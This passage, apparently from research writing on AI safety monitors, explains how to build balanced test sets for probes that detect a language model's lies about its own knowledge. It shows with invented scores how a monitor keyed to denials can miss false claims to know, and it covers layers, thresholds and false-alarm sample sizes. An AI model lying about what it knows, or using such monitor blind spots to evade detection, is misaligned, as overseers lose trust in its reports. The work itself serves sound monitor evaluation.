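A sound test varies polarity and the property of interest independently. For lies about knowledge, this requires four kinds of examples. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean "more deceptive".

| Reply | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | 1 (honest) | 3 (lie) |
| "I do not know the answer" | 7 (lie) | 6 (honest) |

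The lies average 5 and the honest replies 3.5, a difference of 1.5. The denials average 6.5 and the claims to know average 2, a difference of 4.5, so this monitor responds three times as strongly to the denial as to the lie. At a threshold of 5, it would flag both denials and miss the false claim to know. A test set drawn mostly from the left column, like HP-KR, would not reveal the problem because the lies there score 7 and the honest replies 1.

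For a harm monitor, the pairs should include negations that make a request safe, such as "How do I avoid disabling the smoke alarm?", and negations that make it harmful, such as "How do I make sure the smoke alarm doesn't go off in a fire?" There should be equal numbers of both, so that a monitor can't score well by treating every negation as a sign of safety. Any warnings should come before the dangerous text in some examples and after it in others.

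The wording should otherwise match as closely as possible, and a classifier that sees only the text should score near chance on the lies. Matching the question as well is harder, because the same model can't both know and not know an answer. One solution is to train only one of two copies of a model on an invented fact. As a further check, Al Zami and colleagues recommend running the original model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. If its activations also separate the lies from the honest replies, the difference is visible in the text and the test doesn't isolate what the fine-tuned model knows.

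Testers should run the probe at several layers, since the same training method can fail at one layer and work at another. They should choose the final layer and the threshold on separate data. They should then report the share of examples flagged in each of the four groups, because an overall average could hide the fact that a monitor flags every denial.

The groups also have to be large enough to measure rare false alarms. If a monitor flags none of 100 warnings, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, we need about 300 warnings with no alarms. A monitor with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of them.
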